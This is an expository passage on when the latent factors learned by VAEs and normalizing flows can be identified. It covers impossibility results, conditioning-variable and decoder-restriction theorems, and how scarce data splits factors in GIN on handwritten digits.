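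With nonlinear decoders this no longer works, because a map can mix uniform variables and still leave them uniform and independent. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate this with a map that twists a square. If points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the map rotates each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The angle could, for example, fall steadily from 90 degrees at the centre to zero at a distance of 0.5. The point (0.75, 0.5) lies halfway out, so it turns by 45 degrees and lands at about (0.68, 0.68). Every thin ring turns rigidly, so no region gains or loses area and the points stay evenly spread. Inside the circle of radius 0.5, each new coordinate depends on both old ones, while the corners of the square do not move.

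The twist also works for other distributions. Replacing each value of a continuous variable with its percentile makes the variable uniform, so one can convert the factors to percentiles, twist them and convert them back.

Buchholz and colleagues credit the twist to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which showed that independent factors are not identifiable if the decoder may be any smooth, invertible function. That paper also generalised a construction that Darmois had published in 1952, which builds independent variables directly from the data. Suppose that the heights and widths of many handwritten zeros follow a Gaussian distribution with the variances of 5 and the covariance of 4 from the earlier example. We keep the height as the first variable. As the second, we use the percentile of each zero's width among zeros of the same height:

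| Height relative to average | Expected width relative to average | Percentile of a zero 1 mm wider than average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm taller | 2.4 mm wider | 15th |
| 1 mm shorter | 0.8 mm narrower | 91st |

At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so knowing the height doesn't help predict the percentile. The two variables are therefore independent. Together they also determine the zero's height and width exactly. A third measurement can be replaced by its percentile among zeros with the same height and width, and so on.

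We could start the construction with width instead of height, or with height plus the square of width, and build an independent partner in the same way. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that any such quantity could then count as an independent component. We can also reshape the new variables to have the same distributions as the true factors, so even knowing those distributions would not help us identify the factors.

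### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Despite this result, much of the later work on VAEs tried to find the true factors by penalising dependence between latent variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) restated the problem for this field in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one.

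Their proof converts each factor to its percentile, turns the percentile into a standard Gaussian value, rotates the resulting vector and then reverses the first two steps. For two uniform factors and our rotation by 45 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.5) does not move. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.24). Changing only the first factor has changed both new variables. The old and new variables can produce the same data, so a method that uses only the data and separates one set must entangle the other.

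Locatello and colleagues concede that the theorem is perhaps unsurprising. It applies to arbitrary data, and real data may have a structure that favours the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly notes that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Experiments were needed to test whether the VAEs of the time did so.

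Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out. They combined six VAE variants, six penalty strengths per variant and 50 random seeds on seven image datasets with known factors. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All models had ten latent variables and the same network design.

The model variant explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and the variant and penalty strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.

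Someone with unlabelled data would need to recognise the good runs, but quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error or the evidence lower bound, had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also chose the best setting with the help of labels and tested whether it carried over. They counted how often a new model with this setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen one, which should happen about half the time if the choice is worthless:

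| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different disentanglement score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Only the right-hand column applies to a dataset without labels, and the advantage there is small. Strengthening the penalties generally made the values sampled from the encoder less correlated, but it also had the unintended effect of making the encoder's means, which researchers usually interpret, more correlated in all but one of the variants examined.

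The influence of the seed is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it, because the theorem compares models that produce identical data, and VAE training favours some of these models over others. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies showing that it favours decoders whose Jacobian columns are at right angles. For the handwritten zeros, training should then tend to separate size and elongation rather than blend them. This tendency could explain why VAEs often find readable variables, but it leads to the true factors only if those factors also act on the data at right angles.

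The theorem still holds, but theorists have since looked for assumptions under which it does not apply. Hyvärinen and colleagues list time series and restricted classes of decoders, as well as conditioning variables.

### Stirring a volume-preserving flow

Not every restriction on the decoder makes the factors identifiable. GIN's decoder must preserve volume, but Buchholz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that this restriction is not enough without a conditioning variable.

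The proof stirs the latent space like a liquid. Let p be the density of two latent variables. Every point moves with the velocity

(∂p/∂z₂, −∂p/∂z₁),

which is at right angles to the direction in which the density rises fastest. The points therefore flow along the contour lines of the density, and each point keeps the density it started with. The flow also preserves area, because its divergence is ∂²p/∂z₁∂z₂ − ∂²p/∂z₂∂z₁ = 0. Together these two properties leave the distribution unchanged. With more latent variables, one can stir any pair while holding the others still, and then stir another pair.

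The contour lines of a standard Gaussian are circles, and points rotate around them at a speed, in radians per unit of time, equal to the density. After ten units of time, points near the centre have turned by 91 degrees, points at distance 1 by 55 degrees, points at distance 2 by 12 degrees and points at distance 3 by only 1 degree. Rotating the latent vectors in this way before decoding them gives another volume-preserving decoder that produces the same data, but its latent variables are mixtures of the old ones.

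Changing the latent distribution would not prevent stirring, which works for any twice-differentiable density with a bounded gradient. Volume-preserving decoders also fail a weaker test, which Buchholz and colleagues call local identifiability. In this test, we know the decoder at the start, it then changes smoothly, and we always know what it does near the edge of the latent space. This knowledge does not determine a volume-preserving decoder, because the stirring can be confined to the interior. Decoders whose Jacobian columns are at right angles to each other do pass the test.

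Buchholz and colleagues compare volume-preserving maps to incompressible fluids, and GIN's name comes from the same comparison. Preserving volume puts only one condition on the Jacobian at each point, whereas preserving angles would put n(n + 1)/2 − 1 conditions on it, or 307,719 for n = 784 variables.

The theorem does not cover GIN as Sorrenson and colleagues trained it, because any stirring of the latent space would have to move points along the contours of all ten digits' Gaussians at once. With two latent variables, two Gaussians whose contours cross are enough to prevent this. With 784, points have far more freedom to move along all ten sets of contours, so the number of different labels matters. The theorem would apply in full if GIN were trained on sevens alone, so any identifiability GIN has must come from the labels.

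### Posterior collapse

Two models of the same data can also disagree about whether a factor exists. The prior of a latent variable is its distribution before we see a data point, and the posterior is its distribution afterwards. In posterior collapse the two are equal, so the latent variable contains no information about the data. This happens to the inactive variables of a VAE.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, trace collapse to the generative model itself. By Bayes' rule,

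p(z | x) = p(z) · p(x | z) / p(x).

If the data are equally probable for every value of z, then p(x | z) equals p(x), and the posterior equals the prior. The converse also holds, so the posterior collapses exactly when the probability of the data does not depend on z. Wang and colleagues call such a latent variable non-identifiable. This sense of the word is narrower than the one used when comparing two models, because it applies to a single model with fixed parameters.

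In their main example, 5,000 data points form two well-separated clusters. The model first picks one of two labels at random, then draws a vector from that label's Gaussian and passes it through a very flexible decoder. In one best fit, each label has its own cluster, so the label can be inferred for almost every point. In another, both labels share one Gaussian, which the decoder splits into two clusters. The label then has no effect, and its posterior is one half for every point. Both fits reach the highest possible likelihood, so neither more data nor better optimisation would favour the first.

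Collapse can occur without a neural network or an imperfect encoder. Wang and colleagues used random sampling, rather than an encoder, to compute the posterior of a linear model with two latent variables. The posterior approached the prior as they increased the noise. In the simplest case, where a measurement is the sum of a standard Gaussian latent variable and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the posterior variance is σ² / (1 + σ²). It rises from 0.01 at σ = 0.1 to 0.99 at σ = 10, close to the prior variance of one.

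To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues built a VAE whose decoder never maps two latent values to the same output distribution. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, all its latent variables stayed active, compared with about a tenth in an ordinary VAE, and it fitted the test data better. A poor encoder can still cause collapse, even if the exact posterior is informative. The design doesn't prevent rotation either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model as a whole may still not be identifiable. Similarly, a flow's latent vector cannot collapse because the flow is invertible, but its variables can still be arbitrary mixtures of the factors.

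### Distances that survive a change of coordinates

Two navigators who use different coordinate systems will write down different numbers for the same ships but agree on how far apart the ships are. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to latent variables in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*. To measure the distance between two images, they draw a curve between their latent vectors, decode every point on it and measure the length of the resulting path through data space. A small latent step dz contributes the length ‖J(z) dz‖, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path.

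Two decoders that produce the same surface of images also give the same geodesic distance between any two images, because the paths along the surface are the same. Syrota and colleagues prove this for smooth decoders on a bounded latent space, provided that no two latent vectors give the same output and that the Jacobian's columns are linearly independent. Normalizing flows meet these conditions, but an ordinary VAE may not.

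Straight-line distances in latent space have no such guarantee. In the stirred Gaussian, two points in the same direction from the centre, at distances 1 and 2, start out 1 apart. After ten units of time, one has turned 43 degrees further than the other and they are 1.44 apart, although they still represent the same images. Syrota and colleagues prove that straight-line distances can be identifiable only if the surface the data lie on is flat.

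Volumes and angles on the surface are also identifiable, but the length of a single Jacobian column is not, because it depends on the choice of axis. The two flows for the handwritten zeros have columns of different lengths, so their importance spectra differ, even though both decoders multiply areas by 3.

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. They did this for three classes of MNIST digits, using a decoder that met all the conditions, and for CelebA photographs of faces, using a VAE that might not have met them. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances (t statistics of −8.64 and −22.33). The geodesic distances still varied, as expected, because separately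 trained models never produce exactly the same surface.

The method requires a separate optimisation for each geodesic distance and a choice of how to measure length in data space. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units that make this choice easier. It is harder for images of digits, because shifting a thin stroke by two pixels changes as many pixels as erasing it and drawing another one elsewhere.

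Geodesic distances can show which images are close together, but they do not provide axes that could be labelled slant or thickness. Syrota and colleagues suggest looking for "geometric factors", such as principal geodesics, the curved counterpart of principal components. Such factors would not depend on the coordinates a model happens to learn. On a flat surface, however, principal geodesics reduce to principal components, which need not match the true factors.

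## What extra assumptions make the true factors recoverable?

Recovering the true factors requires assumptions that rule out the rotated, twisted and stirred versions of a model. One approach is to let the distribution of the factors depend on an observed label, as GIN does. Others are to restrict the decoder or to assume that the factors form clusters.

### The conditioning-variable theorem

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved the theorem on which GIN rests. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the true factors and u the conditioning variable, which may be a class label, the time of a measurement, earlier values in a time series or almost anything else observed along with the data. Given u, the factors are independent, and each has a log density of the form

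log p(sᵢ | u) = λᵢ₁(u) · Tᵢ₁(sᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u) · Tᵢₖ(sᵢ) + log Qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u).

Only the coefficients λ and the normalising constant Z depend on the label, while the functions T and Q are the same for every label. For a Gaussian, k is 2, the functions T are s and s², and their coefficients are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The decoder can be arbitrarily complicated as long as it never maps two different sets of factors to the same output.

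Khemakhem and colleagues assumed that the number of factors is known. Sorrenson and colleagues dropped this assumption for normalizing flows. In their version, an image depends on the n factors and on noise variables whose distribution is the same for every label. The model has as many latent variables as the image has pixels.

The theorem also requires at least nk + 1 labels with sufficiently varied coefficients. Subtracting one label's coefficients from those of nk others must give nk linearly independent vectors. Coefficients drawn independently at random almost surely satisfy this. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) has a similar condition, which it explains as requiring the conditioning variable to affect the factors strongly and in diverse ways.

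### Subtracting the densities under two labels

Suppose that the model reproduces the distribution of images exactly for every label. For an image x with true factors s, noise ε and latent vector z, the log density under the true process then equals the log density under the model:

log p(s | u) + log p(ε) + log |det J₁(x)| = log p(z | u) + log |det J₂(x)|.

Here J₁ is the Jacobian of the map from images to factors and noise, and J₂ is the Jacobian of the encoder. Neither depends on the label, and nor does the noise. If we write the same equation for another label u₀ and subtract it, these three terms cancel:

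log p(s | u) − log p(s | u₀) = log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀).

The decoders have dropped out, however nonlinear they are. What remains is a relation between the factors and the latent variables.

An example with one Gaussian factor s and three labels shows what the relation contains. Under label 0, s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under label 1 the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is still 1, so subtracting the log density under label 0 from the one under label 1 gives 2s − 2. Under label 2 the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, and subtracting the log density under label 0 gives ⅜s² − log 2. In the model, the latent variable z is also Gaussian for each label, so each difference is a weighted sum of z and z² plus a constant. Both s and s² are therefore weighted sums of z and z², plus constants.

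With n Gaussian factors, there are 2n unknowns: s₁ to sₙ and their squares. Each label after the first supplies one equation, so the count is 2n + 1 labels, or nk + 1 in general.

### Why only shift, scale and reordering remain

For Gaussian factors, the equations for s and s² must agree. Suppose s = a·z + b·z² + c. Squaring this gives a term b²z⁴, but we know that s² contains no power of z higher than z², so b must be zero.

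The same comparison rules out factors that mix latent variables. If s₁ were (z₁ + z₂)/√2, as in a rotation by 45 degrees, then s₁² would be ½z₁² + z₁z₂ + ½z₂². But s₁² must be a weighted sum of the latent variables and their squares, with no products such as z₁z₂. Each factor can therefore depend on only one latent variable, so sᵢ = aᵢ·zⱼ + bᵢ. Two factors cannot share a latent variable, because the equations would then not be independent.

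If a latent variable has the same distribution under every label, its terms cancel in the subtraction, so it cannot appear in the formula for any factor. The model's latent variables therefore split into n that match the factors and the rest, which encode only noise. We can find n by counting the variables whose distribution changes with the label.

Other distributions with two parameters give similar results. For example, gamma-distributed factors are recoverable up to scale, while a factor with an inverse Gaussian distribution may be recovered as its reciprocal. The result is weaker if the label changes only the means. Gaussians with equal, fixed variances and shifting means keep these properties after a rotation, so Khemakhem and colleagues have to exclude such cases to rule out blends of factors.

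### Ten labels for 22 variables

GIN has ten digit labels, and k is 2 for its Gaussians, so the condition 2n + 1 ≤ 10 allows at most four factors. Sorrenson and colleagues state this limit and consider four almost certainly too few for handwriting. Their theorem's guarantee does not cover their 22 variables, which would require 45 labels.

They went ahead anyway because, in their artificial test, GIN recovered the two informative variables about as well with three clusters as with the five the theorem requires. They concluded that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

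That conclusion is plausible because the proof does not use all the available information. It uses only the differences between labels, not the starting equation, which links the densities to the change in volume. But the test shows only that three labels can be enough for two factors in one kind of artificial data. This is weak evidence that ten labels are enough for 22 factors, where the shortfall is much larger.

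Yang and colleagues' theorem needs only two labels, however many factors there are. They assume that the true decoder preserves volume, as the model's decoder does, and that the factors are Gaussian given the label. The two Gaussians in latent space must have the same centre, and the ratio of their standard deviations must be different for every variable. The latent variables then match the factors up to order, scale and shift. The condition on the ratios rules out the rotation that can follow a rescaling. The common centre seems unnecessary in theory, but Yang and colleagues leave removing it to future work.

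If this theorem applied to handwriting, ten labels would be more than enough. But it requires the process from pen strokes to pixels to preserve volume, which we can't check without knowing the factors, whereas the condition it replaces can be checked by counting labels. The theorem also doesn't directly explain the three-cluster test, because the network that scrambled those data did not preserve volume.

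Overlap between the classes matters for both theorems. The subtraction compares the density of the same image under two labels, so it is informative only where an image could plausibly carry either. In theory, Gaussian classes always overlap enough, because a Gaussian density never reaches zero. In a real dataset, some fours look like nines, but hardly any zeros look like ones. Yang and colleagues point out that when two classes are far apart, the encoder can treat them separately, as if there were only one Gaussian.

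### What should the label be?

The factors must be independent once we know the value of the conditioning variable. Sorrenson and colleagues use a causal story to justify choosing the digit label as this variable. A person decides to write a seven, and this decision sets the distribution of the hand movements that produce the digit. They regard the label as a plausible stand-in for whatever happens in the brain, and call the choice of conditioning variables in less obvious cases an important open problem.

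The independence assumption could fail even for digits. Suppose the high-school students in EMNIST slanted their digits more and pressed harder than the Census employees. Slant and line thickness would then be correlated among the sevens, because a strongly slanted seven would more often come from a student. GIN requires these variables to be independent given the digit, so it could not represent them separately and still fit the data. Conditioning on both the digit and the group of writers would solve this problem, but one would first have to know that the groups differ.

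Sorrenson and colleagues suggest two ways to get more labels. One is to split each digit into styles, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. Reaching 45 labels would take four or five styles per digit, and the distributions would have to differ in enough ways across those styles. The other is to use soft labels, such as a 70% probability that an image is a 4 and 30% that it is a 9. Soft labels can take unlimited values, but if a classifier computes them from the image, each image has exactly one. The proof then does not apply as it stands, because it uses the density of one image under several labels.

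### Decoders that preserve angles

Restricting the decoder can make labels unnecessary, but the restriction has to be much stricter than preserving volume. Buchholz and colleagues proved that requiring the decoder to be conformal is enough. A conformal map preserves angles, so at each point the columns of its Jacobian are at right angles and equally long, though their length can vary between points. With three or more independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, the data then determine the factors up to order, sign, shift and one common scale. They proved the same for two factors if each has a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive constants on that range.

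The proof considers two conformal decoders that produce the same data. The map from one set of factors to the other is then also conformal. By Liouville's theorem, such a map in three or more dimensions can only combine shifts, rotations, scaling and inversion, which swaps the inside and outside of a sphere. If the factors are also independent, only the cases familiar from linear ICA remain. Conformal maps onto a curved surface in a higher-dimensional space, such as the space of images, are much more varied, but the argument still holds because it concerns only the map between the two sets of factors.

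Equal column lengths are a strong assumption for handwriting, because a small change in slant would have to alter the image exactly as much as an equal change in line thickness. Buchholz and colleagues also prove a version that allows the scale of each factor to be stretched separately. This version excludes data that a conformal decoder could have produced from two or more Gaussian factors.

An orthogonal decoder keeps the right angles but lets the columns have any length. Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability for this class, and they found exceptions to full identifiability. Take a round Gaussian cloud of points in a plane. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, and steps along them are at right angles. The same is true of distance from the centre and direction around it. The cloud therefore has two orthogonal descriptions with quite different factors,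 and no amount of data can show which is correct. In three dimensions, any cloud that looks the same from all sides causes similar trouble, because one can measure latitude and longitude from any pole. Buchholz and colleagues expected such exceptions to be rare and conjectured that orthogonal decoders are typically identifiable.

### Right angles and all combinations

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, take up this question with two assumptions. Their first is that the decoder f has orthogonal Jacobian columns everywhere:

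(∂f/∂sᵢ) · (∂f/∂sⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

Simon and colleagues add a clause about pairs of decoders that describe the same surface of data. At any point on the surface, each decoder's Jacobian columns give a set of perpendicular axes, and a matrix R gives the rotation between the two sets. If R stays constant when the latent variables move away from some point one at a time, it must also stay constant when they move together. The clause excludes, for instance, axes that turn by an angle of z₁ · z₂. Starting from zero, moving either variable alone leaves this angle at zero, but moving both changes it. They argue that such an effect would belong to a group of factors rather than to any single factor in it.

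The second assumption is that the range of the factors is bounded and forms a box after each factor is stretched separately, so that every combination of values can occur. The factors may still be correlated. For example, temperature usually falls with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

Simon and colleagues prove that, under both assumptions, the data determine the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the box assumption is unnecessary, but the decoder must remain well behaved at the extremes of each factor. This requirement rules out the description by distance and direction, because direction has no effect at the centre of the cloud.

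Requiring the factors to be at right angles is not enough to identify them. In the handwritten zeros, height and width are at right angles, but so are size and elongation. If the heights and widths of many zeros fill a square, their sizes and elongations fill a diamond, in which a zero of the greatest size can have only one elongation. The assumption that all combinations of the factors occur therefore selects height and width. It would select size and elongation if those filled a square instead.

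The proof also uses corners. A map between two boxes must take faces to faces and corners to corners, so the two sets of axes must line up along every edge. Therefore, R doesn't change along any single axis at a corner. The clause about joint movement extends this to all directions, and because the decoders are analytic (given everywhere by convergent power series), R must be constant throughout the box.

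To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on artificial data. The data had 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent, and came from either conformal or more general orthogonal decoders. For each combination, 30 flows had a penalty on Jacobian columns that are not at right angles and 30 did not. All the models fitted the data about equally well. Simon and colleagues scored them by the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average correlation between learned and true factors after the best one-to-one matching. Flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty did much better, often recovering the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

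These results support the theorem where its conditions hold, since every true decoder had right angles by construction. The penalty enforces only the right angles, so the theorem's clause about joint movement may matter little in such cases. Factors are harder to recover from images, where the entropy-ordered flows of Galperin and Köthe had the same penalty but matched the factors of dSprites and Shapes3D poorly. Both datasets include shape, which takes a few separate values, while the theorem covers continuous factors.

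### Removing the right angles from a VAE

Simon and colleagues also use their theory to explain why VAEs often separate factors. Maximum likelihood training favours independent latent variables in flows with a Gaussian latent distribution, just as the KL penalty does in VAEs, but ordinary flows do not separate factors. The usual explanation, that the KL penalty favours independence, is therefore not enough to account for the separation in VAEs.

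A VAE's encoder, by contrast, adds independent noise to each latent variable, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. In the linear decoder for the zeros with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), slightly raising one variable and lowering the other produces nearly the same zero, so the uncertainty about the two variables is correlated. An encoder with independent noise can't represent this correlation, and the mismatch increases the model's loss. With size and elongation as latent variables, the columns are at right angles and the mismatch disappears. The diagonal noise therefore nudges the decoder's columns towards right angles.

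Simon and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the diagonal distribution in a β-VAE's encoder with a flow that can represent correlated noise. They changed nothing else in the network or training procedure, and trained ten models of each kind per dataset. The average mutual information gap fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D. Four other measures of disentanglement also fell on both datasets. Some of these drops are small compared with the variation between runs, but all ten averages fell. This happened even though a more flexible encoder should, if anything, make the latent variables more independent.

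The experiment is good evidence that independence alone does not explain the success of VAEs. It is less direct evidence for the role of right angles, because a flexible encoder may change training in other ways. In the similar experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a flexible encoder reduced the number of latent variables in use.

### Can anyone check these assumptions?

Simon and colleagues treat the right angles as part of the definition of a factor, so they don't think researchers should try to verify them in a dataset. This position is consistent, but it means the theorem is about recovering factors in their sense, which may differ from the quantities that a writer actually varied.

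Moving the bar in a row of pixels to the right changes the ink at its left and right edges by (−1, +1), and widening it symmetrically changes the ink by (+1, +1). The dot product of these changes is −1 + 1 = 0, so position and symmetric width are orthogonal. But if the real process sets the right edge and then the width, a wider bar extends further left, and widening changes the ink by (+1, 0). The dot product with (−1, +1) is now −1, so a model with orthogonal columns could not have these two quantities as its latent variables, even though both varied in the process that produced the data.

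Right angles also depend on the units of the data. If we measure both height and width in millimetres, the directions for size and elongation are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles because their dot product is 0. If we record width in half-millimetres, the directions become (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their dot product is −3, even though the handwriting is the same. For images, changing the contrast in one region has a similar effect. A researcher can measure the angles in a trained decoder, but if training penalized deviations from right angles, finding right angles shows only that the penalty worked.

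The assumption that all combinations of factor values can occur is easier to examine because it concerns the data. If none of a trained model's latent vectors fall in some corner of the box, either the assumption fails or that combination is merely rare. Simon and colleagues accept that a finite dataset may lack combinations that are physically possible. For EMNIST, the assumption could hold at most within each digit, because it requires one connected region and the digits probably form separate ones.

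Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. That theorem allows arbitrary decoders, and its alternative models generally have Jacobian columns that are not at right angles. Excluding those models removes the ambiguity, so the disagreement is about whether real factors change the data in directions at right angles to each other.

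### Decoders in which each factor affects only some measurements

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) also assumes independent factors and needs no labels, but it relies on sparsity instead of right angles. Its condition, called structural sparsity, is that for every factor, some set of measurements has only that factor in common.

Suppose one factor affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 2 and 3, so that the Jacobian columns are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which have four nonzero entries in total. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees gives columns proportional to (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), which have five. Most other angles give six. Choosing the model with the fewest nonzero entries therefore recovers the original factors. The theorem extends this idea to nonlinear decoders and recovers the factors up to order and a separate change of scale for each. If the decoder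 also preserves volume and the factors are Gaussian, each change of scale is linear.

The argument works even for Gaussian factors, which linear ICA cannot recover, because a rotation that leaves their distribution unchanged still makes the Jacobian denser. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* also suggests, based on results on images, that its conditions may hold for a number of real processes.

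Handwriting probably does not meet the condition. A pixel counts as affected by a factor if it responds to that factor under at least one setting of the factors, and almost any pixel where a stroke can fall responds to line thickness. Every set of such pixels therefore has thickness in common, so no other factor can meet the condition, not even one as local as the variable that changes only the lower right stroke of the 2. The condition seems better suited to data such as recordings from many sensors, each close to only a few of the sources.

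### Clusters without labels

An assumption about the distribution of the latent variables can sometimes replace labels. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) assumes that the latent vectors come from a mixture of Gaussians, but that nobody knows which Gaussian produced which data point. The decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and applies a different linear map plus a shift in each. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise affine.

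Wu's theorem requires that every linear map plus a shift, except the identity, changes the mixture. This rules out symmetries like that of a standard Gaussian, which stays the same under rotation. In one dimension, two equally wide Gaussians centred on −1 and 1 violate the condition if they are equally common, because flipping the sign swaps them and leaves the mixture unchanged. If one accounts for 70% of the data and the other for 30%, the flip changes the mixture and can be detected.

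The theorem also excludes coincidences between the mixture and the decoder. Suppose a decoder leaves negative values alone and doubles positive ones. It turns the positive part of a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 into part of a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. If the mixture already contains a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, its negative part, which the decoder leaves alone, looks like part of the same curve, and one can't tell which rule acted on which cluster. Finally, the theorem requires each rule to have a boundary in data space where it alone starts or stops contributing.

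Under these conditions, the data determine the decoder and the latent distribution up to one linear map and a shift. With a further condition, which includes independence within each cluster, only the order, scale and shift of the factors remain undetermined. Two clusters are typically enough, whereas the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires more than 2d labels for d Gaussian factors. Wu credits Kivva and colleagues with the first results for unlabelled mixtures. Those results mostly required that different latent vectors never produce the same data point. Wu requires this only to recover the latent vector of each data point.

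Wu's conditions hold almost surely if the mixture and decoder parameters are drawn at random, although for continuous decoders, which include ReLU networks, the claim about boundaries is still a conjecture. The conditions are also easier to examine than right angles in an unknown process, because one can test a fitted model for symmetries and coincidences and sample its boundaries. These tests show how close the model is to violating each condition, which matters because a nearly symmetric mixture needs far more data. However, standard VAE training enforces none of the conditions, and Wu does not claim to provide an estimation method.

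The theorem doesn't apply to GIN's 22 variables. GIN's layers multiply by exponentials, so its decoder is not piecewise affine. Also, in the theory of Sorrenson and colleagues, a noise variable has the same Gaussian distribution for every digit, so reflecting it about its mean leaves the whole mixture unchanged. Wu has to exclude symmetries of this kind. The theorem also assumes as many latent variables as measurements, so one can't leave the noise variables out.

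## What goes wrong when data are scarce?

The theorem behind GIN assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, which would take unlimited data. In the artificial test of Sorrenson and colleagues, GIN found the two informative variables among ten when it had 100,000 points. With 10,000 points, it recovered the first factor well but split the second between two latent variables. One represented it mainly in the lower two of the five clusters, and the other represented it in the remaining three. The spectrum was also less clear and suggested three informative variables instead of two.

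Counting factors from that spectrum would have given an answer that was off by one. Traversals probably would not have corrected the mistake, because all three variables change the data.

### Gaps between clusters

GIN's loss does little to prevent such a split. For example, the factor might have a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster, and a noise variable a standard deviation of 0.01. GIN can store the factor in latent variable 2 for two clusters and in latent variable 3 for the other three, with the noise in the other variable each time. In every cluster the logarithms of the two standard deviations still add up to log 1 + log 0.01, so the loss hardly changes. Averaged over the five clusters, variable 2 has a variance of (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.0001) / 5, or about 0.4, and variable 3 has about 0.6. Both are far above the noise variance of 0.0001, so the spectrum shows one factor twice.

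To switch between the two arrangements, the network has to rotate the pair of variables by 90 degrees somewhere between the clusters, and it fits any points there badly. These points are the model's only evidence that the factor is the same in both clusters, and there may be very few of them. If two clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 6 apart, about 0.13% of each cluster lies beyond the halfway point. For five equal clusters, that is about three points per cluster in a dataset of 10,000 and 27 in a dataset of 100,000. If the centres are 8 apart, even the larger dataset has less than one such point per cluster on average.

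This fits what Sorrenson and colleagues observed. More data prevented the split as long as the gap between the clusters was not too large.

EMNIST has 24,000 training images of each digit, slightly more than the 20,000 points per cluster in the successful test. But the images have 784 dimensions instead of ten, and a zero looks very different from a one. A split factor would look like one of GIN's local variables, which affect only some digits. Variable 13 changes the upper left stroke of 2, 3 and 7, and variable 17 changes that of 4. These could be two separate factors in handwriting or two pieces of one, and the traversals are compatible with either.

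Scarcity also complicates the proposal to divide the digits into styles. Having 22 factors would require 45 labels, which would leave only about 5,300 images per label.

### A learning rate that is too low

GIN also split factors when the initial learning rate was too low. Sorrenson and colleagues explain that training then gets stuck in a poor local optimum, where no small adjustment improves the solution even though a better one exists.

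Training started at a learning rate of 0.01 for the artificial data and 0.0003 for EMNIST. We can't compare these rates directly, because the network for the artificial data has 4,480 adjustable weights and the one for EMNIST has 2.6 million. Still, the training procedure could cause a split in EMNIST even if there were enough images.

The training loss could help tell the two causes apart. A stuck model has a higher loss than a better run on the same data would reach. When the data are too scarce, the split solution may fit the training points as well as the correct one, so better training would not remove it.

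### What noise does to a spectrum

Random matrix theory describes exactly how limited data affect PCA. Suppose p measurements contain only independent Gaussian noise with variance one. All eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are then one, so the correct spectrum is flat. But the eigenvalues calculated from n samples spread out. *Mathematics of Data Science* explains that, for large p and n with p below n, they fill the range from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))².

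If we add a real factor with variance β along one direction, the true eigenvalue in that direction is 1 + β. The factor produces a separate eigenvalue above the noise only if β is greater than √(p/n). For 100 dimensions, the formulas give:

| Samples | Smallest noise eigenvalue | Largest noise eigenvalue | Variance a factor must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.1 |

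With 400 samples, the top direction seems nine times as important as the bottom one, although all directions are equally unimportant. Very small samples can even create a knee in the spectrum. Fifty data points span at most 50 directions, so at least 50 of the 100 eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the spectrum drops at a point set only by the sample size.

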